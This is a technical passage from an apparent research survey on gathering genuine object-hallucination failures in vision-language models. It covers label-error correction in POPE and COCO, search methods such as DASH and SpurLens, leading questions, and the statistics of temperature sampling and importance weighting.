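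A researcher can get such an estimate by adding a random sample of apparently correct answers to the ones under review. Mixing the two and hiding the model's answers also means that checkers have to judge the picture. Checkers who know they are reviewing only apparent failures also know that the model answered "yes" every time, and this may influence them.

Someone should also look at the model's raw output. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* lists simply searching the text for "yes" or "no" as one evaluation method. With that method, a reply that contains "yes" without affirming the object could be counted as a failure even though both the label and the model are right.

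### What automatic detection of label errors can do

Software can help decide which labels to check first. The usual approach is to run an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and names them, and compare its output with the existing labels. Each mismatch is a possible label error. Penquitt and colleagues tested several versions of this approach on the real errors they had found in COCO.

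Reviewing every mismatch would find 98 percent of the errors, but only 2.1 percent of the mismatches are errors, so a person would have to check about 48 mismatches for each error found. Ranking the mismatches by the detector's confidence was one of the simplest methods tested, and it worked best. At its best threshold, it found 51 percent of all errors, and 38 percent of the cases it flagged were real errors. Three purpose-built methods found only 28 to 33 percent of the errors, with more false alarms. Such methods had looked better in earlier tests because those tests used artificial errors.

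These figures don't transfer directly to yes/no questions because they count slightly misplaced boxes as errors, and these don't affect whether an object is present. Still, a method that misses about half of the errors can't establish that a set of labels is clean. It also can't find errors that the detector shares with the annotators, since there is no mismatch if both label the scooter a motorcycle. The same limitation applies when a detector is the only check on whether an object is absent, as in some of the search methods in the next section.

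### Whether the remaining failures are good enough

This approach leaves few genuine failures to study. Counting the reversed questions once, the three splits together contain at most 114 to 138 for InternVL2.5-78B and 75 to 95 for PaliGemma2-3B (arithmetic). By the earlier power calculation, samples of this size give roughly a 50 to 80 percent chance of detecting a component with an effect of 0.3. That is enough for a first comparison, but it leaves few cases for a separate test of an intervention.

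Both models date from 2024, but newer ones don't necessarily leave fewer genuine failures to collect. In the sample from *To See or To Please*, Qwen3-VL-32B gave 20 false "yes" answers to 100 adversarial questions. Subtracting the formula's 5.9 percentage points for bad labels would leave about 210 genuine failures in the full adversarial split, but because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 110 to 350.

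Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated 5,000 images, ten times as many as POPE uses, and these could supply many more failures. If the images are about as difficult as POPE's, InternVL2.5-78B might produce 520 to 640 genuine failures on questions written by the adversarial rule (our calculation).

That re-annotation increased the number of labelled objects in the 5,000 images by 40 percent, from 36,781 to 51,487, while RePOPE found only 1.7 percent of the "no" labels to be wrong. Much of the difference between the two figures is probably due to further instances of objects that already had a label, such as more people in a crowd, which don't affect a question about whether there is any person in the image. Experts who reviewed a sample of the images estimated that the new annotations still missed 6.1 percent of visible objects, down from 13.1 percent in the original ones, so a person would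 still have to look at each apparent failure.

Augustin and colleagues object instead that COCO's 80 categories are a poor guide to what people ask models about. They compared four groups of 25 categories from OpenImages, another collection of labelled photographs, and found that rare objects cause hallucinations more readily than common ones. They also found that PaliGemma reports an apple in pictures of colourful wellington boots, while the most similar images in COCO's training set don't trigger this error. Relabelling POPE won't add such failures to it.

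This limits what a study of COCO failures can claim, but the failures are still genuine. A circuit found on them would be a circuit for hallucinating common objects, and it would take a separate test to show whether it also explains the apple. Rare categories are also harder to check. The labellers in that study could not rule out small sea snails in some pictures, even when they saw none.

The objection about training data is harder to answer. COCO is so widely used that many models have probably seen its images or labels. In an unusually direct case, *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a model on about 160,000 POPE-format questions about COCO images and then tests it on POPE. Even if the training set contained none of POPE's images, the model would have practised on the same 80 objects and learned from the same style of labelling.

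Such training probably makes failures rarer, and it could also change their causes. Penquitt and colleagues found that detectors trained on the original labels of KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, scored far worse against the new labels. One fell from 74.7 to 26.7 on the standard accuracy score. However, three detectors that accept any object name and were not fine-tuned on KITTI improved. The detectors trained on KITTI had apparently learned its labelling patterns. On COCO, the trained detectors dropped much less, by around 4 or 5 points. But if a vision-language model has also learned COCO's labelling patterns, some of its failures on the reversed questions may reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

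The most direct remedy is to use photographs taken after the model's training data was collected and label them using RePOPE's procedure. InternVL2.5-78B produced 52 to 64 genuine failures per 500 images. At that rate, collecting the 131 failures used in the earlier power calculation would take roughly 1,000 to 1,300 new photographs, with three adversarial questions about each.

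## Searching for images and questions that make the model fail

Correcting the labels makes a set of failures trustworthy but leaves it small. The case for searching is that failures are rare in any one curated collection but plentiful across the much wider range of images and questions a model can be given. Augustin and colleagues make this argument against POPE. They searched a web-scale collection instead and found about 950,000 images on which one of three models apparently reported an absent object.

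A rerun of their method on COCO supports the argument. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to ten objects and 118,000 COCO images. The simpler of the method's two versions found 153 failures for LLaVA-NeXT Mistral, about 15 per object. The same version's results for this model on the web collection work out to about 207 per object. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ten objects were common, and common objects tend to cause fewer hallucinations. The COCO failures were also unevenly spread, with 80 of the 153 involving bottles and none involving traffic lights, toilets or boats.

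A search can vary the image, the absent object the question asks about, or the question's wording. Each method also requires a check that the object is absent, and these checks differ a lot in effort and reliability.

### Choosing which absent object to ask about

The search that takes the least effort keeps the images and changes only the object asked about, as POPE's adversarial split does. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the split's co-occurrence rule with other rules for choosing objects. The study took 2,000 images from Objects365, a collection labelled with 365 categories instead of COCO's 80, and asked about six labelled and six unlabelled objects per image.

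Two of their rules use CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a matching image and text have similar embeddings. They chose the unlabelled objects $d$ in three ways:

- The co-occurrence rule scores $d$ by how often it appears together with a labelled object $p$, as $\text{Count}(p,d)/\text{Count}(p)$.
- The name-similarity rule compares the CLIP embeddings of the two category names. It assumes that objects with similar names tend to look alike.
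- The image-match rule compares the embedding of the name $d$ with the embedding of the image itself, so it can pick up on something in this particular picture that resembles $d$.

None of the rules queries the model under study, so the same questions work for any model. Xie and colleagues report precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that match the labels) and recall $R$ (the share of labelled objects that the model reports). With equal numbers of questions about labelled and unlabelled objects, the hallucination rate is $R(1-P)/P$, which gives the following values (arithmetic):

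| Model | Co-occurrence | Name similarity | Image match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.7% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.3% | 17.6% | 22.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.0% | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.7% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 17.0% | 23.7% | 30.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most cautious of the six models, would produce about 1,900 apparent failures on the 12,000 absent-object questions chosen by image match, at a rate of 16.1 percent.

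It is unclear how many of these failures are genuine. For these three rules, the only evidence that an object is absent is that Objects365's annotators didn't label it. This check takes no extra work, but a better search can also pick more objects that the annotators overlooked, as in POPE's adversarial split. Some of the rise from the first column to the last could therefore come from label errors. The category names are also ambiguous. Augustin and colleagues point out that "glasses" in Objects365 means eyewear, although many pictures show drinking glasses.

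Xie and colleagues also report a hardest setting that combines the three rules, in which precision drops to between 54.5 and 67.8 percent. The drop is less dramatic than it looks. For Qwen2-VL, the figures imply 0.47 false "yes" answers per labelled object, slightly less than the sum of the three separate rates (0.53), as expected if the setting simply pools the three lists of questions and removes duplicates. In that case, precision falls largely because the model has up to three times as many chances to give a false "yes".

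Xie and colleagues' headline result comes from another search, which pairs an object in the image with a false description, such as "red car" for a car of another colour. Precision on COCO images was 9.0 to 23.5 points lower than on POPE's adversarial split, depending on the model. These errors are real, but they aren't object hallucinations, because the object is in the image. Xie and colleagues describe a manual check only for this search.

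### Retrieving real photographs from the web

The method of Augustin and colleagues, which they call DASH, keeps the question fixed and searches for images. It asks "Can you see a ... in this image?" and works through one object at a time:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that often go with the object but don't contain it. For a hummingbird, one description is a garden full of red flowers.
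2. In the more elaborate version, DASH-OPT, an image generator turns each description into a picture. The program then adjusts the picture until the model under study reports the object. The simpler version, DASH-LLM, skips this step.
3. Each description or picture serves as a query that retrieves 20 real images from ReLAION-5B, a web-scale collection, using CLIP similarity. This gives 1,000 candidates per object. The program keeps those for which the model answers "yes" while an object detector finds no sign of the object.
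4. Each surviving image retrieves 50 further real images that resemble it, and these have to pass the same two tests. The program also removes near-duplicates.
5. The program groups similar images into clusters.

The adjustment in step 2 changes the generator's inputs $C$, which determine the picture $q(C)$, to minimize the sum of two losses:

$$L(C) = -\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes} \mid q(C), \text{question}) \;-\; \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\bigr)$$

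The first term is small when the model is confident in "yes", and the second is small when the detector is confident that the object is absent. Without the second term, the easiest way to get a "yes" would be to draw the object. In one example, the starting picture shows a street festival, and LLaVA-NeXT Mistral gives a probability of 0.18 that it contains a fortune cookie. After the adjustment, this probability rises to 0.85, while the detector's probability remains practically zero.

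The generated picture is only a query, and the program doesn't keep it as a failure. Everything in the final set is a real image from the web. Augustin and colleagues ran both versions for 380 objects:

| Model | DASH-LLM, images | DASH-LLM, clusters | DASH-OPT, images | DASH-OPT, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 1,892 | 221,700 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 3,632 | 252,000 | 4,632 |
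| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 2,001 | 133,800 | 3,229 |

These add up to the 950,000 images and just over 19,000 clusters, though an image that several runs found may count more than once.

The clusters from DASH-LLM tend to be unsurprising, like natural waterfalls for "dam". DASH-OPT can move a long way from the original description and find images that a researcher choosing by hand would be unlikely to try. For "dam" with LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, it found ten clusters, compared with four from DASH-LLM, and they included cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet. PaliGemma hallucinates a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist, although the beads in these pictures don't have a leopard pattern.

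The optimization takes 50 to 60 seconds per query on a high-end GPU, or 42 to 50 minutes per object. For PaliGemma, the average object yielded 583 images, which works out to about four seconds of optimization per failure, not counting retrieval and filtering. Access to the images is a more serious obstacle. Yazdan Parast and colleagues ran their comparison on COCO because the search service for ReLAION-5B was private and they found it impractical to compute embeddings for the whole collection.

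### How well an object detector confirms absence

Nobody could check 950,000 images by hand, so DASH uses OWLv2, a detector that accepts any object name and returns boxes with a confidence between 0 and 1. DASH rejects an image if any box for the object has a confidence above 0.1. This threshold is set low so that few images containing the object get through, though it also discards many images that don't contain it.

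To test this, Augustin and colleagues looked at ten random DASH-OPT images for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2 percent of the images and another 7.8 percent were ambiguous, leaving 87 percent as genuine failures, compared with the 52 percent they found among PaliGemma's apparent failures on POPE. The main reason is probably that the model fails more often on these images, rather than that OWLv2 is more reliable than human annotators. When the model fails more often, errors in the check make up a smaller share of its apparent failures.

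Most of the detector's errors came from a few kinds of object. It missed tiny mountain bikes, plush mice, coloured eggs, and some pots and faucets in plain view, and it didn't count trucks or vans as cars. A researcher can therefore check a few images per object and drop the objects where the detector does badly. Checking all the remaining images by hand then takes little work. If 87 percent of them are genuine failures, someone would need to review about 150 to collect the 131 failures used in the earlier power calculation.

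The strict threshold can also exclude genuine failures. If something in the image resembles the object, the detector may report the object for the same reason the model does, and the program then discards the image. Lookalikes are therefore probably underrepresented in DASH's results.

Another problem is that images in a cluster resemble one another by design, so they don't provide independent evidence. If a sample of $n$ failures comes in clusters of size $k$, and the measured effects within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth about

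$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent failures. Four clusters of 50 images each with a correlation of 0.3 would be worth only about 13. It would be much better to take one image from each of 200 clusters, and with 3,895 clusters for PaliGemma there are plenty to choose from.

### Selecting photographs that contain a misleading cue

A researcher without access to billions of images can instead rank the images in an existing dataset. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) ranks real photographs by how strongly they show something that usually accompanies the missing object, such as a feeder for a bird. GPT-4 proposes 32 such cues per object, further prompts filter out unsuitable ones, and OWLv2 scores every image for each remaining cue. Hosseini and colleagues asked the model the same questions, in three wordings, about the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring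 images from COCO, and about 50 of each from ImageNet, another large photo collection. For each object, they report the cue with the largest difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring images.

| Model | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.5% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
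| Llama-3.2-11B | 18.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The results for Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, are the most useful here because most of the other searches used models from 2025 or earlier. At an apparent failure rate of 6.8 percent, testing 100 images for each of the 77 COCO categories in the analysis would give around 520 apparent failures. That would be plenty for a causal comparison if most were genuine.

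Choosing the cue with the largest difference somewhat exaggerates that difference. Even if no cue had any effect, the largest of about 30 chance differences would probably be above zero. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that the effect is real. The exaggeration doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to collect failures.

The labels are a bigger concern, because the detector in this method looks for the cue, and the evidence that the object is absent comes from the dataset. Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO's images often contain them unlabelled. ImageNet's labels are even weaker evidence of absence, because they cover only one main object per photograph. Photographs with a bird feeder are also more likely to contain an unlabelled bird. Human reviewers checked only whether the cue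 was present, and agreed with the detector in 93 percent of cases on COCO and 90 percent on ImageNet. Confirming the hallucinations would require checking the photograph for the object each time the model answered "yes".

### Generating images that cause the failure

Instead of looking for a suitable photograph, a program can make one. Yazdan Parast and colleagues start from a COCO photograph that has no label for the target object and to which the model correctly answers "no". They take the photograph's CLIP embedding $c_0$ and search for a nearby embedding $c$ that minimizes

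$$L(c) = -\log p(\text{yes} \mid \text{question}, \Pi(c)) + \lambda_1 \cos(c, t) + \lambda_2 \lVert c - c_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $\Pi$ is a small network that translates CLIP embeddings into the target model's visual tokens, and $t$ is the embedding of texts that describe the object. The first term rewards a "yes", the second penalizes similarity to the object, and the third keeps the scene close to the original. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms.

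For Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-v1.6, the search stops once the probability of "yes" reaches 0.8, or fails after 100 steps. An image generator then redraws the photograph from the new embedding, with up to four attempts. An attempt succeeds if the model answers "yes" to the new image and OWLv2 doesn't detect the object.

| Model | Starting photographs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9,423 | 2,816 | 29.9% |
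| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 8,786 | 2,468 | 28.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 8,889 | 2,880 | 32.4% |

The starting photographs were the 1,000 that best matched each of ten object names according to CLIP. The method doesn't seem to depend on choosing photographs this way. In a test with four objects and randomly chosen photographs, it succeeded on 309 of 784, although that test used looser settings that allowed bigger changes to the picture.

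The discarded photographs would also be an easy place to start looking for failures. Of the original 10,000, Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" to 577 before any editing, LLaVA-v1.6 to 1,214 and GLM-4.1V to 1,111 (calculated). These are apparent failures on real photographs, and sorting COCO by CLIP similarity was enough to find them. Many could be label errors, since only COCO's labels indicate that the object is absent.

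OWLv2's threshold for the generated images was 0.5, much more permissive than DASH's 0.1. Yazdan Parast and colleagues then asked 40 people whether they could see the object in a sample of the resulting images. About 13.7 percent of the votes on Qwen2.5-VL's images and 11.0 percent of those on LLaVA's were "yes". The voters had no "ambiguous" option, which matters because the method works partly by adding features that resemble the object. In one image the stem of a banana comes to look like the edge of a knife, and in another, vase-like shapes appear as the model's confidence that there is a vase rises. The rule for ambiguous items was meant to settle questions such as whether these shapes count as a vase.

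Each starting photograph takes about 10 seconds, so one success takes roughly 33 seconds. Yazdan Parast and colleagues describe this as five times faster than DASH, but they compare it with the time for one DASH query. A query can lead to a dozen or so real images, so DASH takes less time per failure if the web collection is available.

Each generated image that makes the model hallucinate comes with a nearly identical original on which the model was correct, which makes the pair a convenient starting point for activation patching. The disadvantage is that the generated images are synthetic. In a separate survey, people rated them 3.55 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.56 for images from the same generator without the misleading change. The change therefore had almost no effect on how natural the images looked, but the survey didn't include real photographs, which might have scored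 higher than both.

### Why pixel-level perturbations are a different kind of failure

It would be simpler to skip the image generator and adjust the pixels of a photograph directly. If each pixel value $x_i$ may change by at most a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, the best choice of changes lowers the logit margin $m$ by approximately

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

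A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too faint for a person to notice can add up to a large shift in the margin. Yazdan Parast and colleagues cite two attacks on vision-language models that use such changes.

A hallucination caused by adding a pattern computed from the network's sensitivities would still count as a genuine failure, but nothing in the scene would explain it, and a camera would practically never produce such a pattern. A causal analysis of these images would trace how the network responds to the pattern, which may have little to do with why it reports a nonexistent backpack on a skier in an ordinary photo.

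Augustin and colleagues avoid optimizing pixels directly because this can mislead the model through changes people cannot see. They instead adjust the inputs to an image generator. The generator can only produce pictures somewhat like those it learned from, so changing its inputs has to alter something visible, such as adding beads. They then search for similar real images as a further safeguard. If a generated picture misled the model only through an invisible artefact, real photographs that resemble it should not cause the same error.

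### Removing the object from the image

Another option is to remove the object from a photograph that contains it. Hosseini and colleagues did this using datasets in which annotators had outlined each object. Before encoding, they dropped every visual token that covered the object, so no information about it could spread to neighbouring tokens.

On COCO images with a strong misleading cue, Qwen2-VL reported an absent object 35.3 percent of the time, Llama-3.2 34.8 percent and LLaVA 40.0 percent. Without the cue, the rates were between 15.1 and 16.4 percent. All of these rates are well above those for ordinary photographs without the object.

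This method relies on the object's outline to ensure that the object is absent. Annotators have already drawn the outlines in these datasets, so this check needs no extra annotation. Removing the outlined area does not remove the object's shadow or reflection, or a second example that nobody outlined. The gap may also have the object's shape, which the model could in principle use as a clue. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that such images are unlike anything in the training data. Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 reported objects in 4.0 to 6.6 percent of cases even when the image was completely black. The method produces many failures from few photographs, but these failures are further from ordinary use than failures on retrieved photographs.

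### Changing the wording of the question

A failure may depend on the question as much as on the image. Augustin and colleagues took the images that DASH had found and asked about the same objects in 11 other ways. On average, LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna still answered "yes" 82.3 percent of the time, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral 78.9 percent and PaliGemma 71.6 percent. The averages conceal large differences for PaliGemma, as a selection from the DASH-OPT images shows:

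| Question | PaliGemma | LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | LLaVA-NeXT Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can a ... be seen in the image?" | 87.8% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| "Does the image show a ...?" | 83.2% | 71.2% | 73.3% |
| "Is there a ... in this image?" | 64.3% | 77.1% | 82.8% |
| "Is ... visible in the image?" | 38.5% | 78.2% | 65.5% |
| "Is ... in the image?" | 27.8% | 87.3% | 69.0% |

PaliGemma's training included the question "Is ... in the image?" with correct answers. With that phrasing, its hallucination rate was 31 percent across both versions of DASH. The training evidently reduced hallucinations only for this wording and similar ones.

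Every image in the set was selected because it had produced a "yes" to the question used in the search. Even with the nearly identical wording in the first row, 12 to 17 percent of the failures disappear. Some of the images probably had a logit margin just below zero, so any small change would flip the answer. With a question close to POPE's own wording, PaliGemma no longer fails on about a third of its images.

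Asking each question in several ways takes only a few extra runs per image, and a failure that persists across most wordings is more likely to reflect how the model handles the image than how it handles one sentence. Rewording the question doesn't change whether the object is in the image, so there is no need to check again that it's absent.

Xie and colleagues made a bigger change by giving the model a list of candidate objects to choose from. Qwen2-VL's precision fell in all four settings, but LLaVA-OneVision's rose in all four, so the change doesn't reliably produce more failures. It also removes the fixed pair of "yes" and "no" tokens that makes causal analysis convenient.

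### Leading questions

A question can also take the absent object for granted. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, compared such questions with plain ones on two sets of 3,000 COCO images. For each image they chose a random absent object and a plausible absent one. To find the plausible one, they scored each candidate $d$ by its association with all the objects $p$ in the image, measured by pointwise mutual information:

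$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{p} \log \frac{P(d, p)}{P(d)\,P(p)}$$

Each term is positive if the two objects appear together more often than expected by chance. In a picture of a baseball game, the highest-scoring object judged absent was a baseball cap. The plain question is whether the image contains a baseball cap, and the leading question is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

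The following error rates are for the set whose objects come from COCO's labels. For the leading questions, an error means the model failed to reject the false assumption.

| Model | Plain question, random object | Plain question, plausible object | Leading question, plausible object |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.9% | 35.1% | 58.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 14.4% | 38.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.1% | 13.2% | 40.7% |
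| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.8% | 18.5% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.9% | 45.4% | 93.7% |

Leading questions, which contain a false assumption, are an efficient way to get errors. With them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fails in about 1,060 cases in 3,000 images, nearly double the roughly 560 with yes/no questions. They are less suited to causal analysis, because the model replies in free text and another language model must judge whether the reply rejects the assumption. Part of the increase could also come from the change from yes/no to open questions. Stating the false assumption first and then asking the usual yes/no question would better isolate its effect.

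Khayatan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from the text and from learned associations, because models do well on objects that are present and on random objects that are absent. The evidence for the effect of leading questions is good, since the image and the object stay the same while the question changes. The evidence for learned associations is weaker, because plausible objects are often also harder to rule out visually. Telling a batter's helmet from a baseball cap requires seeing finer detail than confirming that there is no statue, so good results on random objects don't show that the model's vision works equally well on plausible ones.

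The baseball example also shows the limits of the check on absence. An object detector initially detected a cap in that image, but a later stage of the pipeline overruled it. That stage searches for the object with a detector called Grounding-DINO. If the detector finds nothing, the object counts as absent. If it finds something with low confidence, a vision-language model's answer settles it. This needs only computing time, but Khayatan and colleagues don't describe a human check of the resulting labels. A tested model that tends to make the same mistakes as the model used for labeling will also score better than it should. Some of the rates for plausible objects are so high that it would be worth having people review a sample before treating these cases as genuine.

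### Whether searching manufactures the failures

One might object that these methods create the failures they are meant to find. If a program tries thousands of images, or adjusts one until the model answers wrongly, it is guaranteed to get some wrong answers, and we may learn little about the model from them.

Failures on retrieved photographs can reasonably be counted as genuine. The pictures in DASH's results existed before the search, nobody altered them, and a user could upload one and ask the same question. The errors also form clusters, which makes them hard to dismiss as flukes. When PaliGemma reports a leopard in dozens of different pictures of beads, the cause is something the pictures share. Failures on photographs selected by a misleading cue, or on existing images paired with a better-chosen question, can be counted as genuine for the same reasons, as long as someone has confirmed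 that the object is absent.

It doesn't cover generated images or photographs with missing tokens, because the researcher made those inputs. Leading questions are in between. People do ask about things that aren't in a picture, but the question's false assumption helps cause the error, so the result can't substitute for a failure on a plain question.

Finding failures on real photographs shows that they can happen, but not how often a user would meet one. DASH found 950,000 failures in a collection of billions of images, but it examined only images close to its queries and kept only those that misled the model. The results are also skewed towards whatever its queries, filters and detector let through. Web collections also contain cartoons, product pictures and video game screenshots, as well as photographs of everyday scenes.

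## Sampling answers repeatedly at a higher temperature

The search methods all change the images or the questions, so the failures they find depend on what the search selects for. Sampling changes neither, so a researcher can use ordinary photographs and plain questions and have the model answer each question many times at a higher temperature. One reason to prefer this is that optimizing for a behaviour can find cases too rare to ever come up in practice, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Sampling yes/no answers also reduces the checking needed, because one check of the image is enough to grade every answer to the same question.

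### How temperature changes a yes/no answer

Temperature is a number $T$ by which the system divides every logit before it computes the probabilities:

$$p_T(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the scores stay as they are. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the highest-scoring token, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Higher temperatures spread the probability over more tokens. If the system can only draw "yes" or "no", the chance of a "yes" depends on the logit margin $m$ and the temperature:

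$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m/T}}$$

| Logit margin | "Yes" at T = 1 | "Yes" at T = 2 | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.8% | "no" |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | "no" |
| −4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | "yes" |

Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving the margin. At $T = 1$, a question with a margin of 4 produces about 54 times as many failures as one with a margin of 8. At $T = 2$, it produces fewer than 7 times as many. Raising the temperature therefore changes which questions the failures come from, as well as how many there are. If a test had ten questions with a margin of 8 for every one with a margin of 4, the margin-4 questions would account for 84 percent of the failures at $T = 1$ but only 40 percent at $T = 2$.

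The last row of the table shows that raising the temperature also makes some failures rarer. If the model would hallucinate under greedy decoding, sampling at a higher temperature makes it more likely to answer correctly.

These numbers assume that only "yes" or "no" can be drawn. Otherwise, other tokens soon make up most of the draws as the temperature rises. If 100,000 other tokens each score 15 points below "no", they account for about 3 percent of the draws at $T = 1$ and 98 percent at $T = 2$.

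### Why resampling a one-word answer adds no internal evidence

The model finishes computing its scores before the system draws a token, so if a researcher asks the same question about the same image 1,000 times, the internal values before the draw are identical. With a margin of 4 and a temperature of 2, about 119 of the answers will be "yes". Activation patching would give the same indirect effects for those 119 runs as for the 881 "no" runs. The correlation $\rho$ in the earlier formula for clustered failures is 1, so the 119 failures count as one.

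Drawing one answer for each of many questions gives a "yes" group and a "no" group with different internal values, but only because questions with smaller margins get a "yes" more often. Suppose half the questions have a margin of 4 and half have a margin of 8. At $T = 2$, 87 percent of the "yes" group would have the smaller margin, compared with 47 percent of the "no" group. Comparing the two groups would therefore show only about 40 percent of any internal difference between the small-margin and large-margin questions. Sorting the questions by margin separates the two kinds completely and takes one run per question.

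The margin already gives the information that repeated draws would, and a causal study can use it directly as its outcome. Repeated draws are more useful when the scores are hidden, as with some commercial models, but those models are unsuitable for patching.

### What changes in captions

When a model writes a caption, each sampled word becomes part of its input, so a different early word changes the model's internal values at every later position.

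Some of these new hallucinations are consequences of an earlier error. Suppose an image shows a man sitting on a wall, but the model samples "bench" instead. It may then mention a backpack lying on the bench. Both objects are hallucinated, but the model may have added the backpack only because it had already mentioned the bench, so they aren't independent failures. Keeping only the first hallucinated object in each caption reduces this problem, but hallucinations tend to come late, so even the first one usually follows a lot of the model's own text.

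The limit on one-word answers also applies to individual words in a caption. If two captions of the same image are identical up to the point where one says "bench" and the other "wall", the model's internal values before that word are the same in both. Sampling changes those values only by changing the earlier text, which at a high temperature may be text the model would almost never write in normal use.

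In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) classify a hallucinated object as language-based if the model still predicts it when they replace the image with a blank grey one. This test works on greedy captions, where every word was the model's most probable one, but they could not repeat it on captions sampled at $T = 1$, because a sampled word may not have been the most probable even with the original image. Patching studies have the same problem. Patching can be used to investigate why the model ranked "bench" above "wall", but if "bench" ranked third and was sampled by chance, there is no such ranking to explain.

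Extra failures are also least needed for captions, since even recent models often hallucinate in them. For the six main models in that study, 15 to 26 percent of the objects mentioned in greedy captions counted as hallucinated under CHAIR, though some of these were counted wrongly. Sampling can therefore provide new internal states for captions, but not for yes/no questions, where failures are scarce.

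### Importance weights

A researcher who has collected failures at a raised temperature can correct for the heat by giving each output an importance weight, which is its probability at $T = 1$ divided by its probability at the temperature used:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_T(x)}$$

In 1,000 draws at $T = 2$, the question with a margin of 4 gives roughly 119 "yes" answers. Each has a weight of 0.018/0.119, or 0.151, so together they count as 18 failures, or 1.8 percent of the draws, which is the correct rate for $T = 1$. The question with a margin of 8 gives about 18 "yes" answers. Each has a weight of 0.019, so together they count as a third of one failure, and the ratio between the two questions returns to its original 54 to 1.

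A caption's weight is the product of these ratios over all its tokens, which makes it very unstable. Suppose, for simplicity, that every token is a choice between two words with a margin of 2. The model picks the less likely word 11.9 percent of the time at $T = 1$ and 26.9 percent of the time at $T = 2$. The ratio is 1.20 for each likelier word and 0.44 for each less likely one. A 100-token caption drawn at $T = 2$ typically contains about 27 of the less likely words, so its weight is about 0.0002. A caption with 12 of them, the typical number at $T = 1$, would have a weight of about 760. An estimate from captions drawn at the higher temperature therefore depends almost entirely on the few that resemble captions drawn at $T = 1$.

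Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the required number of draws is about $e^D$. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this case is the average logarithm of the weight among outputs drawn at $T = 1$. One of their examples consists of independent two-way choices at two temperatures, just like the simplified caption. In it, $D$ grows in proportion to the number of choices, so the required sample grows exponentially (the values below are arithmetic from their formula):

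| Tokens in the caption | Captions needed per image, T = 1.2 | Captions needed per image, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 | about 4 |
| 50 | about 1 | about 30 |
| 100 | about 2 | about 800 |
| 300 | about 7 | over 500 million |

Real captions aren't made of independent choices, so only the pattern carries over to them. A slight increase in temperature is easy to correct for and still helps somewhat, but correcting a long caption sampled at $T = 2$ is hopeless. At $T = 1.2$, a word with a margin of 4 against it comes up 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent at $T = 1$.

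The variation among the weighted values, which researchers often use to judge such an estimate, can also be misleading. Chatterjee and Diaconis used tosses of a fair coin to estimate the behaviour of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The estimate was clearly wrong, but the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a million draws because nearly all the weights were close to zero and so looked consistent. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend sampling until the largest single weight's share of the total weight is, on average, below a limit such as 1 percent. This check worked well in the coin example, though they also construct a case in which it misses the problem.

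Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, limit how much the weights vary by changing only part of the output. They make a language model more likely to misbehave by adding a vector to its internal values, draw the first few tokens from this altered model, and then switch back to the original, so all later tokens have a ratio of exactly 1. A researcher could similarly raise the temperature for only 20 tokens of a 300-token caption, perhaps near the end, where hallucinations are more common. According to the table, this would require about 4 captions per image instead of 500 million.

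### Measured effects of temperature
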